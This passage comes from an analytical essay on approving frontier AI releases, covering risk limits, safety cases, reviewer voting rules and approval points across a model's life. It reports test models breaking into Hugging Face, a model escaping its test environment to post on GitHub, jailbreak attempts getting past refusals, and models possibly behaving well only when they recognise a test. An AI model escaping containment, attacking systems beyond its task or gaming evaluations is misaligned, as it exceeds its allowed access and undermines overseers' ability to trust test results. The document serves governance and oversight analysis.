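If the hypothetical release has a 0.2% (one in 500) chance of catastrophe in a year, its risk is ten times this limit. If it earned $5 billion instead of $500 million, the expected result for everyone combined would be a gain of $3 billion, and an expected-value test would approve it. The limit would still rule it out, and the company would have to make the model safer before anyone considered the revenue. A harm of $1 trillion is also much worse than 50 deaths, so a regulator would presumably want a stricter limit.

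A limit requires a way to show that an activity falls below it, which is the purpose of a safety case. After an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required offshore operators to submit safety cases to the regulator for acceptance, which put the burden of proof on the operator. If an operator knows too little about a risk, the regulator has a reason to refuse, whereas a board using an investment test can enter its best guess and proceed.

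A developer might argue that a catastrophe would require the model to give an attacker useful help (10%), the filters to miss the request (5%), and the monitoring team to overlook the account (4%). Multiplying these invented figures gives 0.02%, or one in 5,000. But that assumes the filters and the monitoring fail independently. If both depend on the same label, as Anthropic's filters depended on the label that marked traffic as internal, they may fail together, which would raise the risk to 0.5%. Safety case reviewers should spend much of their time looking for such connections.

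OpenAI's May 2026 framework may come closest to a fixed limit among the AI companies' rules. Under it, OpenAI will not deploy a model until it has reduced the remaining risk to acceptable levels, and the rule makes no exception for very profitable models. OpenAI also treats the result of a single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do. But the framework's rules for accepting risk give no probability for "acceptable", so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI has kept within its limit.

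### The case for keeping the sum

Defenders of expected value can reply that the method allows a board to count harm to outsiders. The right-hand column of the table used the same arithmetic as the left, with a larger loss. Governments routinely make such calculations. US agencies value preventing a death at more than $10 million, and at $10 million each, 100,000 deaths come to the $1 trillion in the example.

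A full calculation would also count benefits to outsiders. If customers would gain $1.5 billion beyond what they pay for the model, the total for everyone stays positive up to a risk of 0.2% instead of 0.05%. This reply is correct, and it shows that the gap in the table comes from whose losses the board counts. But someone in the company has to put a price on the harm and estimate its probability, usually while colleagues wait to launch. Small changes in the probability decide the result, and it is hard to prove any of them wrong. A limit at least removes the temptation to keep adding benefits until the total is positive.

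Fixed limits have a similar weakness because they also need probabilities. Reactor designers have decades of data on how often pumps and valves fail, but frontier developers have nothing comparable. Showing with 95% confidence that something fails less than once in 5,000 trials takes about 15,000 trials without a failure. A company could make 15,000 attempts to get past its filters, but it can't run 15,000 trial releases of a dangerous model. Even the filter test would provide little evidence that the filters could stop a new kind of attack.

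Putting a ceiling on a risk is sometimes easier than estimating it. If a model plainly can't design a pathogen, nobody needs to know whether the chance of a catastrophe is one in a million or one in a billion. This argument gets weaker as models improve, and for the strongest ones a strict limit might amount to a ban. Some people would welcome a ban, but they should argue for it openly instead of presenting it as a technical standard.

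Refusing a release also causes harm, including deaths. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes Claude helping teams respond to an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Staff at the World Health Organization's Africa office used to take up to a day to write each outbreak update, and with Claude they take less than an hour. Security teams also used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. This is a company's account of its own product, but delaying such help does some harm.

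A fixed limit on risk is harder to justify when the model can also fix software flaws. Suppose a new model has a 0.05% chance of enabling a $1 trillion attack, but would also find and fix flaws that otherwise carry a 0.1% chance of an equally bad one. Releasing it halves the total risk, yet a limit of 0.02% on the release would forbid it. A sensible rule would allow for this, perhaps by letting the company give the model to defenders first. The exception should require evidence that the release lowers the risk of catastrophe, since accepting a promise of general economic benefit would exempt every profitable model.

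Most release questions are ordinary, such as what to charge or whether a small model for summarising emails is worth maintaining. An investment test suits these decisions, and a safety case for each would waste the time of people who should be studying the dangerous models. The company could apply the limit first and use the business case to choose among the releases that pass. The weakness of this approach is that staff may misclassify a dangerous model as ordinary. OpenAI underestimated its own model before the Hugging Face breach.

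### Anthropic's cost-benefit claim

Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 rated its four main risks in words, from "very low" to "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic then concluded that its continued development and deployment "pass a societal cost-benefit test", because they keep the company in a position to do beneficial things, such as showing that safer practices are workable and informing the world about AI.

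This is better than a business case in two ways. It is supposed to count everyone's losses, including those that a judgment-proof company would leave out of its own calculation. It also covers the company's activities as a whole, so fifty small risks can't be approved one at a time.

As an expected-value test, however, it has no numbers that anyone could check. "Very low" could mean one in 1,000 or one in a million, and in the invented example those fall on opposite sides of society's limit. The main benefit is also unusual, because Anthropic is arguing that the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier. Its executives presumably believed this before they saw the evidence. thezvi sees some merit in the claimed benefits but thinks the company obviously can't be objective about them.

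The ratings don't set a fixed limit either, because Anthropic has not published a rating at which its development would fail the test. In August, according to The Next Web, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from very low to low and again concluded that its development passed. That conclusion may well be correct, since a small risk can grow and still be small, and Anthropic attributed part of the increase to greater uncertainty.

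Outside review has so far concentrated on the risks. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) covered one category of risk in the August report and described their review as relatively lightweight. The company's account of the benefits needs a critic at least as much, because the company has more freedom in how it describes them.

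### Does a rival's risk make yours acceptable?

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy set something close to a fixed limit by committing the company to reduce the absolute risk of its models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The policy now permits marginal risk analysis, which takes account of risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems".

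This is sound expected-value reasoning for one company deciding alone. If a rival's model already provides a pathogen recipe, withholding a second copy prevents little harm. But the reasoning causes problems when the rival uses it too.

Suppose two companies have similar models, and each would earn $500 million from a release. Either model alone would create a 0.2% chance of the $1 trillion harm, and the two together would create a 0.21% chance, since an attacker needs only one. Each company assumes that the other will release, so it counts only the 0.01 percentage points its own model adds, or $100 million of expected harm, and goes ahead. Together they earn $1 billion and create $2.1 billion of expected harm. Each could also claim to be below a limit of 0.02% by counting only the risk it added.

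The word "unavoidably" is wrong because each company treats the other's release as fixed, although the other is making the same decision for the same reason. A company's release may also increase the risk from its rivals. According to thezvi, the August report accepts that Anthropic speeds up AI development elsewhere, as other developers train on Claude's output and use it in their own work. A full marginal analysis would attribute that extra risk to Anthropic.

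A fixed limit on each company's absolute risk avoids this problem, because neither company could use the other's risk to justify its own. But the limit can't stop a company that doesn't adopt it, so Anthropic's worry about pausing alone is reasonable.

Anthropic keeps some safeguards around the argument. It promises to say when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk. If it has a model that can dramatically speed up AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will also delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The model's benefits can't override this requirement for a safety case. But the requirement ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, even if the model is as dangerous as before.

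## Who should be able to stop a release?

How well a limit on catastrophic risk works depends on who decides whether a model falls below it. IT boards are made up of the senior managers with the most at stake in a project. This is a poor way to choose who approves a frontier release, because the people with the most at stake in the release don't work for the company.

### The sponsor's seat

At the bank, the head of payments may well vote on the new payments system. This apparent conflict of interest is mostly useful. The head of payments knows what the system has to do and will have to persuade staff to use it. If the project fails, the payments division loses the money and keeps its old system, so its head has a good reason not to back a bad one.

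The other members help keep the sponsor honest. The head of fraud wants the same forty engineers and other divisions want the same money, so each has a selfish reason to look for flaws in the business case.

The sponsor of a frontier release, perhaps the head of product, also knows a lot about the model and will have to live with the consequences if it fails commercially. But if the model helps someone make a biological weapon, the victims are people outside the company. The other managers are unlikely to oppose the release either, because the sales team wants something to sell, the research team wants revenue for the next training run, and most of them probably own shares.

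Internal deployment may be worse, because the researchers voting on whether to use a model could be the people who most want its help. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research propose giving this decision to an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board and an Internal Deployment Team. These bodies would use technical monitoring and human review to supervise internal deployment and enforce the company's safety framework and its rules on who may use a model. A separate board is a good idea if its members don't need the model for their own work. Otherwise, they would have the same conflict of interest as IT steering committee members who vote on projects they sponsor.

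An AI company still needs the sponsor to explain how customers will use the model and what a delay would cost, but the sponsor shouldn't vote on whether a catastrophic risk is acceptable. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, comes close to this arrangement. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, its Frontier AI Governance Board consists of the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. Judging by their titles, none of them is responsible for launching products.

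### How many approvals?

The economists Sah and Stiglitz studied how the number of approvals an organisation requires affects the mistakes it makes. According to *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026), their 1986 and 1988 papers compared organisations where any one member can approve a project, organisations where every member must approve it, and the rules in between. When every member must approve, each has a veto, so the organisation approves fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones.

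Suppose three reviewers each catch a dangerous release 70% of the time and wrongly object to a safe one 10% of the time. They make their mistakes independently. Under majority rule, a dangerous release gets through if at least two of them miss the danger:

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

If each has a veto, it gets through only if all three miss the danger:

0.3³ = 0.027

Individual vetoes also block more safe releases than a majority vote does. If three reviewers each have a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe release, independently of one another, a majority vote wrongly blocks 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or about 3% of safe releases. If any one reviewer can veto, the figure is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

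| Rule | Dangerous releases that get through | Safe releases that it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 30% | 10% |
| Majority of three | 22% | 3% |
| Veto for each of three | 3% | 27% |
| Majority of three, including a sponsor who always approves | 51% | 1% |
| Veto for each of three, including a sponsor who always approves | 9% | 19% |
| Any objection goes to a leader, who overrides half of them at random | 51% | 14% |
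| Majority of three, plus approval by an equally accurate outside body | 6% | 13% |

Giving one of the three seats to the sponsor more than doubles the number of dangerous releases that majority voting approves, because the sponsor needs only one other vote. Under the veto rule, either of the other two reviewers can still block a dangerous model, so the sponsor's seat does harm only by replacing a competent reviewer. A company that insists on seating sponsors should therefore at least avoid majority voting.

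The best rule depends on what each mistake costs. Li and Hai (2026) prove in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* that, for a model like this one, the best rule is stricter when false approvals cost more. The benefits agency's claims system had a 70% chance of gaining $10 million and a 30% chance of losing as much. At those odds, switching from a majority to three vetoes blocks three more good projects for each additional bad one. A majority is better here because a bad project costs the agency no more than a missed good one.

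In the earlier example of frontier releases, 10% of proposed models are dangerous, each dangerous one has a 2% chance of doing $1 trillion of harm, and a release earns $500 million. Out of 1,000 proposals, three vetoes would stop about 19 more dangerous releases than a majority vote would, but would also block about 219 more safe ones. The stricter rule is worth having if a dangerous release costs more than about 12 times as much as blocking a safe one.

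Counting everyone's losses, a dangerous release costs 39 times as much ($19.5 billion against $500 million). But the company can lose at most $100 billion, so a dangerous release costs it only three times as much ($1.5 billion against $500 million). Its shareholders should therefore prefer majority voting, while everyone else should prefer vetoes. Because the company doesn't bear losses above its limit, it can choose the wrong voting rule as well as approve the wrong release.

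A veto usually leads to more tests or stronger safeguards rather than cancellation, so blocking 27% of safe releases may delay them by only a few weeks. Resubmission is a bigger problem. If a team submits the same dangerous model ten times and the reviewers judge it afresh each time, the chance that they approve it at least once rises from 3% to about 24%. Reviewers should require an answer to the original objection before they vote again.

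### Advice that leaders may override

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company's leadership override its Safety Advisory Group. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends removing that power.

The power to override objections is worrying. In the table, a leader who overrides half of all objections at random lets through 51% of dangerous releases, which is worse than letting a single reviewer decide. A leader with good judgement, who overrode 80% of the mistaken objections but only 10% of the correct ones, would let through about 12% of dangerous releases and block only 5% of safe ones. Many people would choose that over either a majority vote or three vetoes.

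The chief executive is unlikely to judge the danger as well as the group, whose members have studied the model's abilities more closely and have less to gain from a launch. The chief executive may know more about what competitors are doing or who would benefit from the model, and that knowledge is a better reason to override the group than a different interpretation of the biology tests.

Ending the override also has a drawback. Members can be frank when they only advise, but once their objection is enough to stop a launch, they will face more pressure to withdraw it, and the company will have more reason to appoint agreeable people. A reasonable compromise is to let the chief executive override the group only with written reasons and the board's approval before the release, because the board may otherwise use its existing power to reverse a decision only after the model is public.

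*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on an early version of the policy, goes further and proposes that a risky deployment should need the agreement of four groups, each of which could also halt work immediately in an emergency. It argues that such a rule would have prevented the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, because the engineers could advise against the launch but not veto it. A veto probably would have stopped the launch if the engineers had used it, but they might not have, because managers who can't overrule engineers can still pressure them to withdraw an objection.

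The Future of Life Institute thinks it is unclear which of Google DeepMind's internal bodies, if any, can halt a deployment independently of the company's executives. If the executives can overrule all three councils, the councils may not constrain them any more than a single advisory group would.

Similar weaknesses appear across the companies' published rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from December 2025, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The median governance score was 20%, and Google DeepMind scored 12%, Meta 15% and xAI 16%.

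Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead, but seven scored 10% or less for having a body or person able to challenge management. OpenAI received 90% for its advisory group but only 50% on the ability to challenge management, because its leaders can make decisions without involving the group.

The scores measure documents, so a careful company with a vague policy would do badly. They also go out of date quickly, and Anthropic, which had the highest governance score at 49%, has since replaced the policy it was based on. A company that copied the best rule on each point from the other eleven would score 75% on governance, which may be the most useful figure. Most of the gap could therefore be closed with rules that some competitor has already written, although following them is harder than writing them.

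### Reviewers who make the same mistake

Three reviewers catch more than one only if they don't all miss the same things. At an AI company, they probably read the same report, by the same evaluation team, about the same tests. Suppose that in half the cases the report leads all three to the same conclusion, so they vote as a single reviewer would. If any one of them can veto a release, they let through 16% of dangerous releases, instead of the 3% they would let through if they always judged independently. If a majority decides, they let through 26% instead of 22%. Vetoes are still safer than a majority vote, but by much less.

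Adding reviewers doesn't solve this. Li and Hai give a formula for the share of cases that an infinitely large committee would get wrong under majority rule:

error = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

Here p is each reviewer's chance of being right, and ρ is the correlation between reviewers' judgements, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a score into a probability, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With p at 70% and ρ at 0.6, even an infinitely large committee lets through 25% of dangerous releases, while three independent reviewers with the same p, deciding by majority, let through 22%. A company would do better to add one reviewer with a separate source of information than ten who read the same report.

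The value of 0.6 is close to what Li and Hai measured between openly available AI models from different families when the models approved or rejected items in tasks such as fact-checking and code review. Nobody seems to have measured it for an AI company's safety staff, who may be more or less independent than those models.

The measurements apply more directly when companies use AI models as reviewers, as Anthropic did when it had Claude review its misalignment assessment. Repeated answers from the same model were almost perfectly correlated, and taking the majority of three barely reduced the errors, so asking Claude three times adds little to asking it once.

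A unanimous vote can even be a bad sign. Li and Hai show that if reviewers' judgements are more closely correlated on bad cases than on good ones, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence that a case is good. This could easily happen with a model that recognises when it is being tested and behaves well until the test is over, because every reviewer would see the same excellent results.

In Li and Hai's tests, about 82% of the improvement over majority voting came from setting the number of required approvals according to how serious each kind of mistake would be. The rest came from allowing for correlation between reviewers' judgments. An AI company that can't estimate that correlation still has good reason to require more than a majority for its most dangerous models.

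### OpenAI's vetoes over training runs

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026 tackle both the shared information and the voting rule, though for training runs rather than releases. The fullest account is by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The procedure has four main parts:

1. The team writes a safety case for starting or continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run.
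2. Someone from another team writes a dissent, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate assessment of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
4. The senior leaders in charge of the run answer for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews.

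The written dissent is the best part. It gives the senior reviewers a second account of the risk, so they depend less on the team that wants to proceed. It also makes disagreement somebody's job, which helps because an engineer who objects uninvited may look disloyal. An engineer assigned to object has a reason to do it well, because an empty dissent looks lazy.

The dissent could still become a formality, because dissenters have a reason to go easy on colleagues who may later review their work. Asking the dissenter to run some new tests, instead of only criticising the team's results, would make it harder to write a polite but worthless dissent.

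The vetoes matter because two of the three leaders that 卜 names, the head of research and the chief scientist, are on the research side. In a majority vote, those two could approve every run over the objection of the head of safety. With vetoes, the head of safety can stop a run alone. If the other two approved everything and the head of safety objected to 70% of dangerous runs, vetoes would let through 30% of the dangerous runs, while a majority vote would let through all of them.

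OpenAI's head of safety can veto a training run under the guidelines, but its Safety Advisory Group can only advise on a release under the Preparedness Framework. Either decision can expose outsiders to harm, so the weaker check on releases seems hard to justify. OpenAI describes the guidelines as initial and expects them to change, so it may remove this difference.

Vetoes are also less independent when the people who hold them share a boss. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president in July, as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. If a later head of safety reports to a vice-president who wants the run to continue, two of the vetoes may in practice work as one.

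All the reviewers also share an employer. By 9 October OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026). The three had accused the company of putting corporate interests before safety. One of them, Jasmine Wang, had co-led OpenAI's programme on safety cases.

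In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. They deny being the source of a press leak and say they acted within the working norms of the time. This is one side of a dispute, and OpenAI may have had good reasons for dismissing them. But whoever was right, if staff can't tell which kinds of disagreement could get them fired, some will keep quiet, and a reviewer who has a veto may be too afraid to use it.

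### Approval by an outside body

An outside body has a different employer and need not gain anything from the launch. In the table, requiring its approval as well as that of a majority of insiders cuts the dangerous releases that get through from 22% to 6%. This rule blocks 13% of safe releases, about half as many as three internal vetoes would. These figures assume that the outsiders run their own tests. If they only read the company's report, they make the same mistakes as the three internal reviewers.

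Governments can already overrule a frontier company and stop a release in some circumstances. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a model with extra safeguards, and the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension within days, according to the Future of Life Institute. The department used an export-control directive and cited national security. The case is a poor template for approval, though, because the order came after the public had access, and anyone who meant to misuse the model had a few days to do so.

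Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues against relying on outside auditors who could halt development until a company answers their concerns. Nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of being dangerous is safe, so the auditors would have to make unprincipled judgements. Given the strong pressure to keep going, Westover expects companies to carry on much as before, but with the auditors' approval.

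A weak outside check could do real harm if insiders relied on it. Three insiders with vetoes, each catching 70% of dangerous releases, together let through 2.7%. Suppose the company adds an outside body that catches only 30%, and the insiders relax because someone else is checking, so that each now catches 50%. The four together let through about 9%, more than three times as many as before.

Westover's objection is a stronger argument against replacing internal vetoes with an outside one than against having both. If nobody can show that a model is safe, a regulator that puts the burden of proof on the company should refuse permission. It might not dare to, particularly if a refusal would hold back the country's leading AI company while foreign competitors went ahead. Westover also points out that blocking dangerous deployments doesn't reduce some other risks, such as the theft of a company's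 research by people who would misuse it.

### A single accountable executive

Shared responsibility can make a committee careless. Each of three veto holders may assume that the other two have read the technical appendix. If each then catches only 40% of dangerous releases, the three together let through 22%, the same share as careful reviewers deciding by majority vote. An executive who has to sign alone can't assume that someone else has read the appendix, and can also halt a release at any hour without calling a meeting.

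This is why the federal rules give so much responsibility to an agency's CIO, and why the Future of Life Institute wants Google DeepMind to appoint an executive risk officer. Few AI companies have one. Eight of the twelve assessed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored zero on this point. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, but it was unclear whether the officer was meant to make decisions or challenge those who made them. The two jobs conflict, because an officer who has approved a launch has a reason to defend that decision when doubts arise later.

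Accountability is also less useful for catastrophic risks, because dismissing an executive after a pandemic does not compensate the victims. The prospect of blame may still make the executive more careful beforehand, but only as much as the fear of losing a job and reputation can. A sole reviewer who catches 70% of dangerous releases still lets through 30%, even if the company has clearly recorded who is responsible.

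A company can get most of the benefit by separating the job of proposing a release from the power to stop it. One executive would propose the release, sign the safety case and answer for it afterwards. A risk officer from outside the launch team would hold a veto, as would one or two other people with their own sources of information. All of them would have to agree to a release, but any one of them could halt it in an emergency. The board should appoint and remove the veto holders, because a chief executive could otherwise override them by replacing them.

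## At which points should approval be required?

A veto is only useful if the decision reaches the veto holder in time. At the bank, the investment review board considers the new payments system before funding it, at the end of each stage of the build, and before launch. It considers the system again some months later, in the post-implementation review. The reviews up to launch all come before the bank takes on the next part of the risk, so a refusal can still avoid that part.

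The risks of a frontier model arise in a different order. The model can do harm while its developers are still training and testing it, so a company that copies the bank's approval gates has to work out when in the model's life cycle to apply them.

### From the decision to train to the latest update

When a company is deciding whether to train a model, the model can't yet hurt anyone, and the company can still cancel for the price of the computing power it has reserved. Refusing approval is cheapest at this point, but the approvers also know the least about the model. They can at least set conditions for training, such as how staff will monitor the model and which test results will stop the run.

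During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and test them. By then the model may be running code and using other software, so it can already act on the world. It is also valuable enough to steal. Gomez and colleagues list theft, internal misuse and harmful actions by autonomous systems among the dangers before public deployment. If a checkpoint looks dangerous, the company can return to an earlier one, but that doesn't undo anything the model did to someone else's computers.

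Internal deployment gives the model more users and usually more access. Anthropic's policy describes how a model used heavily inside an AI company could interfere with the training of its successors and the evidence about their safety. The company can withdraw the model in an afternoon, but checking all the code it wrote would take much longer.

| Point in a model's life | Nearest IT gate | Harm already possible | What the company can still undo |
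|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to train | Funding | None from the model itself | Everything except money already committed |
| Checkpoints and tests in training | Review at the end of a stage | Break-ins by a model with tools; theft of the model | The training, by returning to an earlier copy |
| Internal deployment | Pilot among staff | Misuse by staff; sabotage of the company's research | Staff access, but not the model's past work |
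| Limited release | Pilot with selected customers | Misuse by those customers, or by someone using their accounts | Access for a short list of users |
| General release | Launch | Misuse by anyone | Future access, unless the company has published the weights |
| Later changes | Change approval and post-implementation review | As for general release, perhaps with safeguards built for a weaker version | The change, by restoring the previous version |

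Companies already test models at several of these points. According to METR, their policies commonly schedule tests before deployment, during training and after deployment. A test is a gate only if work has to stop until somebody accepts the result.

### OpenAI from July to September 2026

The Hugging Face break-in happened during OpenAI's internal testing, after earlier warnings. A team first saw models under test reaching the open internet about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. The agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI didn't find out until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

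OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. A day earlier, it had described a separate incident in which it paused an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, explains that after the incident the company first paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed these jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning also followed the incident, and OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts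 of its development over safety.

A second problem involved Astra, which had no part in the break-in. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyber capability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

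OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. The formal finding probably changed little, because the company had been applying its strictest controls to Astra since it first suspected that the model met the threshold. OpenAI began the release on 3 September, offering Astra to a limited set of organisations that day and to all paying ChatGPT users and outside developers "over the coming days" (announcement quoted by the blogger Willison, 2026).

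Astra, the released model, had more protection than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, while Sol refused 59%, according to OpenAI's "Path to Astra" post. About one attempt in twelve still got past Astra's own refusals, so separate filters and account monitoring had to catch it. OpenAI also built tests, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests when run without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, although a model might also have behaved well because it recognised the test.

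### Why the launch gate came too late

OpenAI believes, based on tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in, but it had not applied them to its own testing. A stricter approval process at launch would have made no difference, because the model involved had not reached that stage.

An IT board that is unsure about a release would normally ask for more testing, but testing a frontier model can itself be dangerous. Approvers need evidence of a model's cyber skills before a release, and one test of those skills got out of control. While OpenAI was measuring how well Astra could exploit known software flaws, the model found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. A test like this needs its own approval, covering what the model can reach and who is watching it.

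A launch gate can't prevent harm that a model causes before release. As an invented example, suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each month of causing a serious break-in during testing and internal use, and the company keeps it in-house for six months. The chance of a serious break-in before launch is then about 0.6%, even if the gate removes all the risk from release.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, takes a similar view. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage them.

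The launch gate is still necessary. Before release, a terrorist who wants a model's help has to steal the model or recruit an employee, but after release a subscription may be enough. Earlier gates should supplement the launch gate, and it would be a mistake for a company to move all its scrutiny to the training stage.

### Approving internal deployment

It is hard to say when internal deployment begins. A researcher tries out a checkpoint, then a few colleagues do, and a month later the model is writing half the team's code. If approval depends on someone announcing a deployment, the review may never happen.

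A company could instead require approval whenever it gives the model a new permission, such as to run code, connect to the internet, access the training systems, or work overnight without supervision. OpenAI did something similar after the break-in by reviewing jobs according to what the model could reach. Permissions are also easier to check than abilities, because a permission has to appear in a system's settings.

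Anthropic's 30-day rule for internal models governs publication, and the 30 days start only when the company determines that a model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. If staff began using a model on 1 March and the company made that determination on 20 March, it could wait until 19 April to publish, after seven weeks of use.

Thirty days is a reasonable time to write a careful analysis, and publishing one gives outsiders something to criticise. But OpenAI released Astra 27 days after suspecting it was Critical. The rule also doesn't cover a model that is dangerous only because it would be good at helping human hackers. Anthropic's August report describes a review before internal deployment, and that review is the more valuable protection. The company should add that review to its policy and keep the 30 days for publication.

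OpenAI's rules also cover internal use unevenly. Its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development for Critical models. Its newer Frontier Governance Framework applies to released models, but to internal ones only "in some cases", for risks that involve evading oversight. Europe's reporting rules may have a similar gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that they may not apply to the model that carried out most of the break-in.

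Outside testers have also usually become involved late. According to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, third parties have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment, although the risks depend on how developers use the models internally. Anthropic's formal outside reviews can happen even later. The company sends a Risk Report to its reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. By then, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved the report. Anthropic hopes reviewers will finish before the board and trust see a report, and may later require this.

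GovAI recommends continuous assessment by outsiders working inside the company, with detailed reports at least every quarter. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot that OpenAI began in November with four research organisations. Quarterly reports can't serve as an approval point for a model that goes from first test to staff use in three weeks. GovAI also asks for clear ways for assessors to escalate concerns, which will matter more than the reports when a problem is already under way.

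### Matching scrutiny to risk

In federal IT governance, senior boards review expensive projects and junior boards review cheap ones. The idea transfers well to AI if the company sorts models by danger instead of cost. OpenAI's May framework sorts them this way for cyberattacks. A Tier 1 model gives help equivalent to what public sources offer, or some technical assistance with known methods. A Tier 2 model removes obstacles that stop small groups from attacking on a large scale. Tier 3 is defined in almost the same words as the Critical threshold that Astra met.

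The tiers need a rule for doubtful cases, because a model's abilities are harder to measure than a project's budget. When OpenAI can't rule out the higher level, it assumes that level applies, as it did with Astra. This puts the burden of uncertainty on the company, which can reduce it by running more tests. If the lower level were assumed instead, a team that tested less would find fewer reasons to stop.

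OpenAI had also sorted its activities by risk, but incorrectly. Before the break-in, it concentrated monitoring on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the most dangerous, and did not monitor all other jobs in which a model used tools. The new rules cover all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, and any use of Astra with tools.

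The approval tier should depend on both what the model can do and what it can access. A model that is very good at hacking but runs on an isolated machine may need less supervision than a mediocre one with the company's passwords. Staff will still misclassify some jobs, so someone should regularly check a few from the lowest tier.

Tiers also allow a lighter process for internal use than for release. Under a 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, a model with certain dangerous abilities had to withstand intensive attempts to break its safeguards before general access. For internal use, safety testing and sufficiently trusted customers, the company could rely on access controls and monitoring instead. The lighter process is reasonable for the risk that a user will build a weapon, since the company knows its employees, but less reasonable for the risk that the model itself will misbehave, because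 the internal version may have more access than any customer would give it.

### Staged release with a way back

A bank might move one branch to a new payments system before moving the rest, and keep the old system running in case it has to switch back. AI companies can copy this almost exactly when they provide a model through their own servers. A company that publishes the weights can't do this, so it should treat publication as a final step with a separate approval.

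OpenAI staged Astra's release by ability as well as by date. Ordinary customers got the model within days, but its advanced cybersecurity functions went first to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders planned later. This is a better design than releasing the whole model to a few people first, because most customers get what they want while the company limits the most dangerous functions to users it can monitor.

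What a limited release can teach depends on how common the problem is. Suppose one user in 10,000 would find a serious way to misuse the model. A trial with 1,000 users has only about a 10% chance of including such a person:

1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.095

The company would need about 30,000 trial users for a 95% chance of seeing any misuse. This estimate is optimistic, because companies run trials with trusted customers, who are less likely to attempt misuse. A trial without incidents is therefore poor evidence that the model won't help a terrorist, though it is good evidence that the model won't frustrate ordinary business users.

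Limited release is still worthwhile against rare misuse because it gives defenders time to prepare. If they get a strong hacking model a month before everyone else, they can fix some of the flaws it would have helped attackers find. The head start has to be long enough for them to install the fixes, and a few days probably isn't.

The company should also keep the previous version available and practise switching back to it before general release. If customers have rebuilt their work around the new model, withdrawing it may be so disruptive that nobody wants to give the order.

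### Triggers for another review

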